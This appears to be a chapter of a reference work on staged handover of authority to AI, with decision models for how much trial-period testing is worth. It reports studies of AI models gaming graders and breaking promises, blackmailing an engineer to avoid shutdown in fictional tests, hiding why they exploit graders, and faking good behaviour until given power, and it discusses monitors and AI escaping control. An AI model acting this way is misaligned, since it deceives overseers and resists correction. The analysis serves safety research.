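The similarity of copies has one advantage. If all copies have the same disposition, planners who catch one misbehaving learn something about all the others. For the same reason, planners will usually learn more by testing a few copies in many different situations than by testing many copies in the same one.

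### Good behaviour before authority

All these calculations assume that the AI behaves the same way during the trial stage as it would later. Littlewood and Strigini make the same assumption about ordinary software. Test results predict performance in use only if the test cases are typical of real use, and a program that is reliable at one site may be unreliable at another. Engineers can meet this condition by choosing test cases carefully, because ordinary software does not adjust its behavior to pass a test.

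An untrustworthy AI that wants more authority has a reason to pass the trial. The better it understands this, the closer its chance of passing is to a trustworthy AI's. The table extends the earlier example, in which planners start out 80 percent confident that the AI is trustworthy, and a trustworthy AI passes 95 percent of the time.

| False-pass rate | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
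|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 97 percent | 18 percent |
| 40 percent | 90 percent | 25 percent |
| 70 percent | 84 percent | 40 percent |
| 90 percent | 81 percent | 67 percent |
| 95 percent | 80 percent | 80 percent |

When the false-pass rate is 90 percent, a pass provides almost no evidence that the AI is trustworthy. A failure lowers planners' confidence from 80 to 67 percent, but even an untrustworthy AI fails only one time in ten. As the false-pass rate rises, the stage can justify less exposure.

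An AI can behave differently when people are judging it even if it has no plan to seize power. During training, an automated process called a grader scores a model's output, and the model may learn to aim for high scores instead of what its developers want. Both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies tasks they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

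They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On questions of coding style, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or company leaders, while their choices between users and leaders changed comparatively little.

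Reviewers who saw only the second copy of the late version would have seen it keep its promise 91 percent of the time. They might well have passed it, although its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. In a stage of delegation, the planners are in the grader's position, and once the AI has full authority, there may be nobody left to grade it. The result shows that training can produce a large gap without anyone intending it. But the 78-point figure is not an estimate for AI systems that companies release, because it comes from unfinished versions of a model and one kind of coding task.

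### Training that improves only the test

Developers can raise the false-pass rate by accident when they try to correct an AI that has failed. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional situations that tempted Anthropic's models to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of them. The researchers then trained it on similar situations in several ways:

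- About 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted the temptation lowered the rate only to 15 percent.
- Examples in which the AI also explained the values behind its choice lowered the rate to about 3 percent.
- Almost three times as much of this improved material lowered it to about 1 percent.

After training on situations like those in the original test, misbehaviour almost disappeared on that test but did not fall on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way.

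The researchers got better results from a very different kind of training. They wrote conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI, which had no power or temptation of its own, gave thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations matched the best result on the original test with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did better on the audits.

A good test score is a better guide to how an AI will behave elsewhere if its training looked nothing like the test. Suppose an AI fails a stage, and developers retrain it on the cases it got wrong and then repeat the stage. If this raises the chance that an untrustworthy AI passes from 40 to 90 percent, an AI with an 80 percent chance of being trustworthy after the retraining would have only an 81 percent chance after passing, instead of 90 percent. Planners should keep some situations out of all training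 and judge the retrained AI on those. These situations will also gradually become less informative if developers keep discarding versions that fail until one passes, but much more slowly than if developers trained on them.

The problem is probably getting worse, because models increasingly recognise tests and their written reasoning is becoming less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than they expected.

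### What planners can still learn

One reply is that planners can start with weaker systems, which are worse at deceiving people. Redwood Research adds that people can oversee a less capable AI more easily on any given task and have a somewhat better chance of recovering if they trust it by mistake. But a full transfer makes sense only once an AI is roughly as capable as top human experts, and human experts can be good liars. Planners could instead test a much weaker AI, but they would have to assume that its successor has the same character. Engineers make a similar inference when each new design differs only slightly from a trusted one. Littlewood and Strigini point out, however, that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are.

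Redwood Research also proposes that developers first rule out the reasons why behavioural tests might badly mislead them, above all an AI that consistently fakes good behaviour. Developers could then use these tests to learn about everything else, including whether the AI does good work on problems where no human can check the answer. This order is sensible, but the first step, which is the hardest, depends on evidence from outside the trial stage.

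Some of that evidence could come from the model's internal activity, which may reveal what it is representing even when its actions and written reasoning do not. Højmark and colleagues describe two examples from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training scores fell, which suggests that the representation had been influencing its behaviour.

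Such a check can help even if every untrustworthy AI behaves perfectly during the stage. Suppose 95 percent of trustworthy AIs and 50 percent of untrustworthy ones pass it. A pass would then raise planners' confidence that an AI is trustworthy from 80 to 88 percent, whereas good behavior during the stage would not raise it at all.

These methods are still imprecise. Vaid measured how strongly a small open model represented cheating as permitted. The scale ran from 0, the level for an agent working alone, to 1, the level for an agent told that it could cheat. Agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49 and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, but the margins of error overlapped. Researchers also need examples of a state before they can build a detector for it, and they have few confirmed examples of a capable AI planning to betray people. And if developers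 train a model until a detector stops flagging it, they may only teach the model to represent the same state in a form that the detector misses.

Planners can estimate how often a check fails by trying it on AI systems that they know to be untrustworthy. Anthropic built one to test auditing methods. Its researchers taught the model a list of 52 mistakes that automated graders supposedly make, trained it to exploit 47 of them, and confirmed that it also exploited the other five. They also trained it never to admit why it exploited them. Before studying o3, Højmark and colleagues similarly trained separate models to please a grader, users or company leaders. On a set of short programming tasks, their method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

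The 3/n rule also applies to these trials. If a check catches all of 20 planted deceivers, its false-pass rate could be as high as 14 percent. Even at that rate, a pass would raise planners' confidence from 80 to 96 percent, so even 20 trials would be well worth running. The main doubt is whether an AI that researchers deliberately made deceptive is as hard to catch as one that became deceptive on its own.

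A stage can also expose incompetence and honest error, provided the AI is not covertly underperforming. An AI that misjudges an attack or misunderstands its instructions does not time its mistakes, so they can appear before it is powerful. Suppose an AI has an 80 percent chance of being trustworthy, a 15 percent chance of being well-meaning but careless, and a 5 percent chance of only pretending to be trustworthy. In this example, trustworthy AIs and pretenders each pass a stage 95 percent of the time, and careless ones pass 20 percent of the time.

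| Stages passed | Trustworthy | Careless | Pretending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 percent | 15.0 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 1 | 90.7 percent | 3.6 percent | 5.7 percent |
| 2 | 93.4 percent | 0.8 percent | 5.8 percent |
| 3 | 94.0 percent | 0.2 percent | 5.9 percent |

The first stage helps a great deal because it removes most of the danger from carelessness, but the third helps very little. However many stages the AI passes, planners' confidence cannot rise above 94.1 percent, and the chance that it is pretending increases slightly.

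Planners who overlook this will become much too confident. Overall, about 39 percent of untrustworthy AIs pass the first stage. If planners treat each stage as a fresh test with the same 39 percent false-pass rate, then after three passes they will put the chance that the AI is untrustworthy at 1.7 percent when it is 6 percent, because most untrustworthy AIs that pass the first stage will also pass the next. To learn more after the first stage or two, planners need a different kind of evidence, such as an internal check or a job in which a pretender would have more to gain by acting at once.

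### Failures postponed to greater power

A test that catches only early failures could make matters worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks, four feet above the ground, for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would only fall from a greater height. They argue that safety measures for AI may be like the chalk. If AI is sure to cause a disaster eventually, if disasters get worse as AI gains power, and if safety measures postpone the first disaster until AI is more powerful, then those measures do more harm than good.

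This can happen in a staged transfer. In the earlier figures, an untrustworthy AI does damage worth 20 if it fails a stage and 150 if it receives full authority. With a false-pass rate of 40 percent, the average loss from an untrustworthy AI is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 150 = 72. If developers then train the AI on the stage's own cases, and this raises the false-pass rate to 90 percent without making the AI more trustworthy, the average loss rises to 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 150 = 137.

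The argument is much weaker against stages in general, because planners can withdraw an AI that fails. If they did so reliably, most of the 60 percent of untrustworthy AIs that fail would never reach full authority. The first premise, that a disaster is certain, is also doubtful. Cappelen and colleagues defend it by arguing that safety depends on fallible people and machines, that preventing every disaster requires far more precision than causing one, and that even a brief lapse could be fatal. These are good reasons to expect some failure if AI goes on gaining power forever, but they are weaker for a short period that ends with people either trusting an AI or refusing to.

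Cappelen and colleagues also consider the reply that people learn from failures. They answer that the same reasoning applies to every later climb, and that human institutions are slow to apply what they learn. The first answer holds only if nothing important changes between climbs, which is the point in dispute. The second is more serious, because organisations often repair a failing project and carry on. Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks that one bad enough failure would end all climbing.

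Their argument gives planners a reason to include real temptations in the early stages, so that failures happen sooner, when an AI that gives in can do the least damage. It does not favour a one-time transfer, because an AI that received full authority at once would first fail when it could do the most damage.

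## Calculating whether a stage is worth its exposure

A stage adds exposure but gives planners a result they can act on. The model below, devised for this reference, illustrates that tradeoff. Its inputs are invented, but it is simple enough to work through by hand and rerun with other numbers.

### Five inputs and one comparison

In the model, an AI is either trustworthy or not. Every path ends in either success, scored 1, or catastrophe, scored 0. Giving the AI full authority always leads to success if it is trustworthy and to catastrophe if it is not.

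- **q** is the chance that the AI is trustworthy, here 0.8.
- **s** is the true-pass rate, the chance that a trustworthy AI passes the stage, here 0.95.
- **f** is the false-pass rate, here 0.3.
- **B** is the chance that the fallback succeeds, here 0.6.
- **e** is the exposure of the stage.

An immediate transfer is worth q, so planners who can't run a stage first should transfer if q is at least B. Redwood Research uses the term "indifference point" for the level at which deferring to AI becomes better than the alternatives, and warns that deferring at that point might become extremely risky as time runs out.

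Planners who run one stage transfer authority after a pass and turn to the fallback after a failure. Their chance of success is

(1 − e)[qs + B(q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f))].

The part in square brackets is easier to follow with 100 such AIs:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 80 trustworthy AIs | 76 | 4 |
| 20 untrustworthy AIs | 6 | 14 |

Immediate transfers would succeed 80 times. With a stage, the 76 trustworthy AIs that pass succeed, and the fallback succeeds in 60 percent of the 18 cases that fail, or 10.8. The total is 86.8. In general, the gain before subtracting exposure is

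G = (1 − q)(1 − f)B − q(1 − s)(1 − B).

G equals the successes planners gain by rejecting untrustworthy AIs minus those they lose by rejecting trustworthy ones. Here G is 0.084 − 0.016 = 0.068.

A stage is just worth having when (1 − e)(q + G) = q. The break-even exposure is therefore

e = G/(q + G) = 0.068/0.868 ≈ 7.8 percent.

At an outside hazard of 1 percent a month, exposure reaches that level after 8.2 months, and at 3 percent a month, after 2.7 months. A three-month stage would raise the chance of success from 80 to 84.2 percent at the lower hazard but reduce it to 79.3 percent at the higher. Planners who are unsure of the hazard rate may therefore be unsure whether to run the stage, even if they agree about everything else.

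### When a failure no longer changes the decision

An AI that wants authority has a reason to pass, so the false-pass rate could be much higher than 30 percent. At 80 percent, G falls to 0.008, and the stage justifies only about one month of exposure at 1 percent a month. Above 86.7 percent, the stage is worth nothing, even if it adds no exposure.

This happens because trustworthy AIs sometimes fail too. At a false-pass rate of 90 percent, for example, 4 of the 80 trustworthy AIs and 2 of the 20 untrustworthy ones fail. An AI that fails is still 67 percent likely to be trustworthy, which is above the 60 percent that the fallback offers. Planners should therefore transfer authority whether the AI passes or fails.

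Slightly improving such a weak test may achieve nothing. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains that information that barely changes people's beliefs is worthless unless they were already close to changing their decision. Lowering the false-pass rate from 95 to 87 percent would not help these planners, but each further reduction of ten percentage points would raise their chance of success by 1.2 percentage points.

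A stage is also worth less if its test rejects trustworthy AIs. If the true-pass rate were 80 percent instead of 95, G would fall from 0.068 to 0.020, and planners should accept at most 2.5 months of exposure at 1 percent a month. When most AIs are trustworthy, failing a fifth of them cancels most of the benefit of catching untrustworthy ones.

The calculation also assumes that planners act on a failure, but people sometimes ignore test results. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues, 2013) notes that health workers in earlier studies had often treated patients for malaria after a negative test. If planners ignored half of all failures and transferred authority anyway, the gain would halve, and the longest worthwhile stage would fall from 8.2 months to 4.2.

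### How sure planners are beforehand

Medicine has used this kind of calculation for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer considered a doctor who can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test that carries its own risk. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease and showed that the test is useful only between them. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing.

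A transfer of authority takes the place of treatment here, and a trustworthy AI takes the place of a patient who needs it. If the stage adds no exposure, the thresholds are 32 and 95 percent. The table keeps the other inputs as before:

| Chance that the AI is trustworthy | Best choice without a stage | Chance of success without a stage | With a stage, before exposure | Longest worthwhile stage at 1 percent a month |
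|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | Fallback | 60 percent | 60 percent | None |
| 40 percent | Fallback | 60 percent | 64.4 percent | 7.1 months |
| 60 percent | Either | 60 percent | 75.6 percent | 23.1 months |
| 80 percent | Transfer | 80 percent | 86.8 percent | 8.2 months |
| 90 percent | Transfer | 90 percent | 92.4 percent | 2.6 months |
| 95 percent | Transfer | 95 percent | 95.2 percent | 6 days |

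Planners who start with 30 percent confidence would use the fallback even after a pass, so their chance of success stays at 60 percent. If they start with 95 percent confidence, a stage should last less than a week. A three-month test can therefore be sensible for one developer but a waste of time for another that has better evidence from elsewhere.

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) uses essentially the same formula for the value of a medical test, but subtracts the test's harm as a fixed amount. The staged-delegation model multiplies by 1 − e instead, because a catastrophe during the stage destroys whatever would have followed.

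Any harm from the stage narrows the range of beliefs about the AI for which the stage is worthwhile. A three-month stage at 1 percent a month is worthwhile only if planners put the chance that the AI is trustworthy between 35 and 89 percent. In this example, the range disappears when total exposure reaches 20.6 percent, which takes 23 months at 1 percent a month. At that point, planners should not run the stage, whatever they believe about the AI.

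Bisoffi and colleagues calculate the equivalent limit for malaria tests in Burkina Faso, which they call the maximal test cost. For young children in the rainy season, the limit was €0.44 but a test cost €0.71, so nurses would do better to treat feverish children without testing. In the dry season the limit was €0.85, so testing could be worthwhile in principle. But a feverish child's chance of having malaria was 3.2 percent, just above the 2.8 percent threshold for treating without a test. The threshold is that low because malaria is much more dangerous than the treatment.

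### What planners would do after a failure

A stage's value depends as much on the quality of the fallback as on the quality of the test. Lowering the fallback's chance of success from 60 to 30 percent reduces G from 0.068 to 0.014, even if the test is just as accurate, because catching an untrustworthy AI then usually leads to a different catastrophe.

| Chance that the fallback succeeds | Longest worthwhile stage at 1 percent a month |
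|---|---|
| 20 percent | None |
| 30 percent | 1.7 months |
| 60 percent | 8.2 months |
| 80 percent | 12.2 months |
| 90 percent | 2.4 months |
| 95 percent | None |

A safer fallback makes the stage more valuable only until the fallback is 80 percent safe, the same as the planners' confidence in the AI. Beyond that, they would choose the fallback if there were no stage, and the safer it is, the less they gain by switching to the AI after a pass. A pass raises their confidence to 92.7 percent, so if the fallback is safer than that, they should use it and skip the stage.

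Realistic values could lie almost anywhere in the table. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans that depend on different amounts of political will, and estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under the best plan and 75 percent under the worst. Some of the plans prepare for a handoff, so these are not estimates for a fallback. But if a fallback's chance of success varied as widely, from 93 to 25 percent, planners should keep human control without running a stage at 93 percent, and allow a stage of at most 19 days at 25 percent.

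Sixty percent may be optimistic for a developer with rivals close behind. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes a plan for a careful company with a lead of one to twelve months, and calls takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan.

A fallback may also get worse during the stage. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would slow AI development by international agreement, and Rodriguez and Cox report that it allows a pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. That would be a strong fallback while it lasted. But *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* reports the plan's own warning that a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the longer it lasted, the more likely someone would be to secretly build a superintelligent AI. If the fallback's chance of success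 fell from 60 to 50 percent during the stage, the longest worthwhile stage would be 6.1 months instead of 8.2. Planners who expect to lose their alternatives should therefore test sooner and more quickly.

Many people would hesitate to transfer authority at 60 or even 80 percent confidence, however poor the fallback. Doctors are similarly reluctant to treat tuberculosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability of disease at which doctors say they would start treatment with the probability above which treatment does more good than harm. Doctors usually say 20 to 50 percent, while calculations for one common form of the disease give 2 or 3 percent. One explanation is that doctors consider causing a death worse than allowing one. The calculations may also omit real considerations, such as pressure on hospitals.

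In the example, planners who insisted on 95 percent confidence would refuse the transfer both before the stage and after a pass. They would get the fallback's 60 percent chance of success instead of the 80 percent from an immediate transfer, and the stage would only add exposure. Demanding near-certainty can therefore lower the chance of success, unless planners have a good fallback or a test strong enough to make them nearly certain.

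### Harm during the stage

In the model so far, planners can always withdraw an untrustworthy AI in time. Suppose instead that an untrustworthy AI has a 20 percent chance of doing irreparable harm during the stage. Of the 14 untrustworthy AIs that would have failed, 2.8 now cause a catastrophe first. This reduces the number of successes by 60 percent of 2.8, or about 1.7. The longest worthwhile stage falls from 8.2 months to 6.2 months.

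The reduction is modest because the alternative was to give the same AI full authority at once. A three-month stage at 1 percent a month would remain worthwhile until the chance of irreparable harm reached 52 percent. But if planners would otherwise have refused the transfer, the stage gives a possibly hostile AI power it would not have had. If they start out 50 percent confident in the AI, the same 20 percent chance of irreparable harm shortens the longest worthwhile stage from 15.4 months to 9.2. Being able to actually withdraw an AI therefore matters more when planners trust it less.

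### Repeating the stage

Planners might want to run the stage again. Of the original 100 AIs, 82 passed the first stage, and 76 of those are trustworthy. In a second stage with the same error rates, 3.8 trustworthy AIs and 4.2 untrustworthy ones would fail. Rejecting the untrustworthy ones adds 2.5 successes and rejecting the trustworthy ones loses 1.5, so the second stage gains about one success among 82 AIs. That gain justifies 1.3 months of exposure at a risk of 1 percent a month, compared with 8.2 months for the first stage.

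A third stage is worth nothing because its result would not change the decision. By then, 97.6 percent of the remaining AIs are trustworthy, and one that failed the third stage would still be 74 percent likely to be trustworthy, so planners would do better to transfer authority to it anyway.

| Stage | Confidence before it | Confidence after a failure | Longest worthwhile stage at 1 percent a month |
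|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 percent | 22 percent | 8.2 months |
| Second | 92.7 percent | 48 percent | 1.3 months |
| Third | 97.6 percent | 74 percent | None |

Repeating a stage stops being worthwhile even though a small chance of disaster remains. After an AI passes twice, there is still a 2.4 percent chance that it is untrustworthy, but another stage with the same error rates would reject too many trustworthy AIs to be worth the reduction in risk.

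A different rule for combining results could give a third stage a little value. Böttcher and Felder distinguish between treating a patient only if every test is positive and treating if any test is positive. By analogy, planners could decide to repeat a failed third stage and refuse the AI only if it fails again. Two failures in a row would lower their confidence to 17 percent, well below the fallback's 60 percent. Under this rule, the third stage and its repeat could each last about 18 days at a risk of 1 percent a month.

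A failure at the first stage is harder to make up for. An AI that fails this stage and then passes a retest is only 48 percent likely to be trustworthy, so one successful retest should not be enough for planners to transfer authority.

Planners with two different tests also have to choose which to run first. Böttcher and Felder show that if a patient needs a positive result on both, the order does not affect what doctors learn but does affect cost, because they run the second test only after a positive first result. Doctors should therefore tend to start with the test that is cheaper, less harmful and less likely to be positive. For AI tests lasting two weeks and a month, each with the error rates above, running the shorter one first would save only about three days on average, because 82 percent of AIs pass the first test and go on to the second.

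### What the model leaves out

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a firm builds skill during a pilot. The break-even calculation has no equivalent of that skill, and it also ignores improvements to the AI itself. If work during the stage made one in ten untrustworthy AIs trustworthy before the final result, the longest worthwhile stage would rise from 8.2 months to 9.4. If the work only taught untrustworthy AIs to pass, raising the false-pass rate from 30 to 50 percent, the longest worthwhile stage would fall to 5.4 months.

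Success and failure are also less certain than the model assumes. Redwood Research hopes that moderately aligned AI systems could improve their own alignment after a transfer, so an AI that falls short of the standard might still succeed. If an untrustworthy AI had a 20 percent chance of doing so, the longest worthwhile stage would be 4.7 months, because an immediate transfer would be less dangerous. Conversely, a trustworthy AI might fail through bad luck or lack of time. If it succeeded only 90 percent of the time, rejecting a good AI would do less harm, and a stage could last 9.5 months.

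The figures probably overstate the value of repeated stages, because they treat each stage as an independent test. In the example, the second stage is not worth running if more than 58 percent of the untrustworthy AIs that passed the first would also pass the second. Böttcher and Felder make the same assumption about medical tests and acknowledge that real results may be correlated.

*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* proposes that developers make repeated tests more informative by copying an AI or resetting its memory, then giving it simulated tasks that resemble the real one. The AI would not know whether or how often it had been tested before, so it could not behave well for a known number of tests and then stop. This might lower the false-pass rate, but only if the simulation is convincing. The method would be difficult to use in a live stage, where the AI does months of real work that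 depends on remembering what happened.

People who agree on every probability could still disagree about whether to run a stage, because they also value successful outcomes differently. The model scores a future that advanced AI manages well and one in which people keep control and survive without it equally. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that for people alive today, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Someone who shares that view might count survival through the fallback as half as good as a successful transfer. A 60 percent chance of surviving through the fallback would then be worth 0.3, and the longest worthwhile stage would be 1.7 months.

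### Delegating to an imperfectly aligned AI

The model treats every AI as either trustworthy or untrustworthy, but people routinely delegate to doctors and financial advisers whose interests differ somewhat from their own. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when an AI is aligned enough to delegate to. Their answer depends on how closely the AI's values match the delegator's, how accurate its beliefs are, and its "reach", the range of actions open to it.

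They find that a person should be willing to hand over any decision whatsoever only under very strict conditions. If the AI shares the person's values, the person must trust its judgment completely. This means that on learning the AI expects a choice to bring at least a certain benefit, the person must expect at least that much too. If their values may differ, the person must also expect to agree with the AI's preferences after learning exactly what it believes and wants.

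Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, a person has no idea whether it will rain and will soon be offered a bet on it at a price not yet known. The AI always favors the correct outcome but is far too cautious, giving rain a probability of 60 percent when it is certain and 40 percent when it is impossible. Whatever the price, the person should let the AI decide whether to take the bet, even though it will turn down some expensive bets that are sure to win. Its caution would matter if it had to make many other kinds of decision.

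Better information does not always make up for different values. In another example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and she gains 2 on average by always opening it. Bob can rule out one of the two amounts that are not in the box before choosing. If he shared her values, he would earn her 2.33 on average. But half the time he values an opened box at 4 more than she does, and half the time at 3 less. As a result, he earns her only about 1.92, less than the 2 she gets by always opening the box, so she should choose for herself.

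Reach can reverse such a conclusion because it changes which problems arise. Suppose Alice and Bob now have the same values and beliefs, and each faces one box chosen at random from those they can reach. Alice can reach three boxes, and she gains about 0.67 on average by opening the box she faces only if it is worth opening. Bob can reach the same three and two better ones, and he gains 1.90 on average. Alice should delegate to him as long as he keeps less than the difference of 1.23 for himself. Herrmann and colleagues add that extra reach can make delegation much worse if it gives an agent access to terrible options.

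In the break-even model, planners compare two numbers, q and B, which do not reflect this difference. An AI with full authority might be able to stop a rival or negotiate an agreement when people could not, which would make a transfer attractive despite some misalignment. It could also manipulate people in ways that no human could. A stage in which the AI has only narrow powers reveals little about either possibility.

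A full transfer, however, requires only that the AI's results be better on average than the fallback's, over the situations that each would meet. It does not require the strict conditions for handing over any decision, under which planners would have to prefer the AI's choice in every possible situation. Transferring authority to an AI that succeeds 65 percent of the time is better than relying on a fallback that succeeds 60 percent of the time, even though the AI is far from perfectly aligned.

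Planners could also limit an AI's discretion permanently instead of choosing between full authority and none. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who lets an AI of unknown alignment decide which people should receive a treatment. The designer can limit how many people the AI may treat and how much information it receives. A designer who will accept little risk should delegate only the cases with the most uncertain outcomes, adding clearer cases as the acceptable risk rises. This suggests a fourth option between holding at a stage and completing the transfer of authority, although a limited AI might be unable to end the risk period.

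Where decisions are small and frequent, planners may not need to calculate any of this in advance. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a person could repeatedly choose between deciding and delegating, track the results and gradually favour whichever works better. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning method of this kind approached the best policy. But they caution that people can learn less by trial and error as the stakes rise, and planners may be able to choose a full transfer only once.

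## Dividing a limited lead between testing and action

The break-even calculation can justify a longer stage than a developer has time to run. The main example justified a stage of up to 8.2 months, but a company whose nearest rival is six months behind does not have that long. It also should not spend all six months on testing, because the AI systems that receive authority will need part of the lead to deal with the rival before it builds something dangerous.

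### The roadmap's four phases

The AI Futures Project's alignment roadmap, by its own description a very rough draft, plans for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company's leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but would lean towards going ahead.

| Phase | When it begins | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | Research on models too weak to be a major danger themselves |
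| Mitigation and elicitation | AI makes AI research labour about three times as productive | Controlling AI systems that may be scheming, and getting useful safety research out of them |
| Pause | AI is capable enough for a transfer, whether or not it is trustworthy | Making that AI trustworthy and good at safety work, without raising its general capability |
| After the transfer | People hand over authority | AI systems run the project with whatever lead remains |

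The pause uses most of the lead. It starts when AI is just capable enough for a transfer to be possible, which includes being able to automate both AI research and continuing safety research. By then AI can speed up safety work a great deal, and researchers can study the system they may have to trust. A more capable AI would be harder to control. This timing makes sense only if safeguards keep the danger fairly low until the pause begins. The right moment may also be hard to recognise. One very uncertain estimate is that such an AI would speed up AI research by 5 to 100 times.

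The roadmap allows for other timings. If safeguards stop working sooner, the company might pause sooner. If rivals advance mainly by stealing its models and methods, the company loses almost none of its lead by slowing down early, because the rivals slow down too. The company might instead go beyond the minimum if people could still control a stronger model and check its work fast enough to benefit from it.

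After the transfer, the AI systems have to stop anyone else from building a misaligned superintelligence, which takes time. If they find a way to align AI that barely slows development, they can give it to competitors. If safety still slows development substantially, competitors that skip it will move faster, and the AI systems would have to stay ahead of them, persuade governments to restrain them or sabotage them.

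### How much lead to keep

How much time the AI systems need depends on how hard it is to keep their successors trustworthy. According to Greenblatt, this might take negligible work compared with making the successors more capable if researchers have already found a method that works at every level of capability, or ten times as much work if they have not. Over a whole period of rapid self-improvement, it might require a total of three months of lead. The AI systems would not need all three months at the start, because they could gain time along the way by negotiating with rivals or pushing for new laws.

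Greenblatt tentatively estimates a better than 90 percent chance of success with about a month of lead, assuming the AI systems start out well aligned. The rest of the lead has to go toward getting them to that point. Greenblatt expects planners to have to guess how to divide the time, since they probably won't know how much the AI systems need. Elsewhere, Greenblatt has suggested giving such systems more than three years before anyone has to build something much smarter, so a month is closer to a minimum than a goal.

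A month of lead can allow more work after the transfer than before it. The roadmap estimates that in the second phase, which lasts until AI can outperform the best human programmers, safety research will go about three times as fast as it would without AI, so three months of lead would provide about nine months of ordinary research. After the transfer, systems that think 30 times as fast as people could fit two and a half years of thought into one month. This is a strong reason to save some of the lead for them, but only if they are trustworthy.

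An invented example shows how planners might divide the lead. Suppose the AI has a 60 percent chance of being trustworthy when the pause begins, and each month of testing and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk. A trustworthy AI succeeds 90 percent of the time with one month of lead and 99 percent with two, so each extra month cuts its chance of failure tenfold. An untrustworthy AI always fails. If the lead is L months and planners use T of them before the transfer, the chance of success is

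(1 − 0.4 × 0.8^T) × (1 − 0.1^(L − T)).

| Total lead | Best time before the transfer | Lead left for the AI | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 1 month | 54 percent |
| 3 months | 1.6 months | 1.4 months | 69 percent |
| 6 months | 4.2 months | 1.8 months | 83 percent |
| 12 months | 9.7 months | 2.3 months | 95 percent |

As the lead grows, most of the extra time should go to testing, because a trustworthy AI soon has enough time to act. With a lead of only one month, any testing does more harm than good, and the chance of success is 54 percent. The fallback in the earlier example had a 60 percent chance, so planners with a fallback that good should not transfer authority at all.

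In this example, it is safer to leave the AI too much time than too little. Suppose planners with six months of lead reserve 1.8 months for the AI, but it needs three times as long as they assumed to reach each level of success. Their chance of success is 63 percent, compared with 72 percent under the best split. If they instead reserve 3.3 months for an AI that needs much less, their chance is 78 percent, compared with 83 percent under the best split.

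Greenblatt mostly rejects the idea of saving time by transferring authority to a more capable AI that works faster, because people still need months beforehand to make the transfer safe. Suppose this preparation takes three months and the AI then has to do work that would take people 20 months. An AI that works 20 times as fast finishes in one month, and one that works 500 times as fast finishes in just over a day. The total falls only from four months to just over three, and the more capable AI is harder to trust.

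### The case for an early handoff

In 2026 a reader of Greenblatt's work summarised the argument in a diagram and posted it on an online forum. In the diagram, a careful company tries to minimise the sum of outside risk and the risk that its own AI escapes human control. The company chooses how much of its lead to spend training larger models, how to divide the rest between evaluating the AI and using it, and how closely people oversee the AI's work.

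| Change | Effect on loss of control | Effect on outside risk |
|---|---|---|
| Train a larger model | AI is better at scheming and perhaps more likely to scheme | AI is more able but has less time to act |
| Evaluate for longer | Fewer schemers get through | AI has less time to act |
| Oversee more closely | Schemers find it harder to take over | AI does less, because it has to wait for people |

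Suppose a rival is three months from an AI that can rapidly improve itself. Dealing with that danger might require the equivalent of 25 to 125 years of research in machine learning, philosophy and other fields. To finish in three months, the company would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people normally do.

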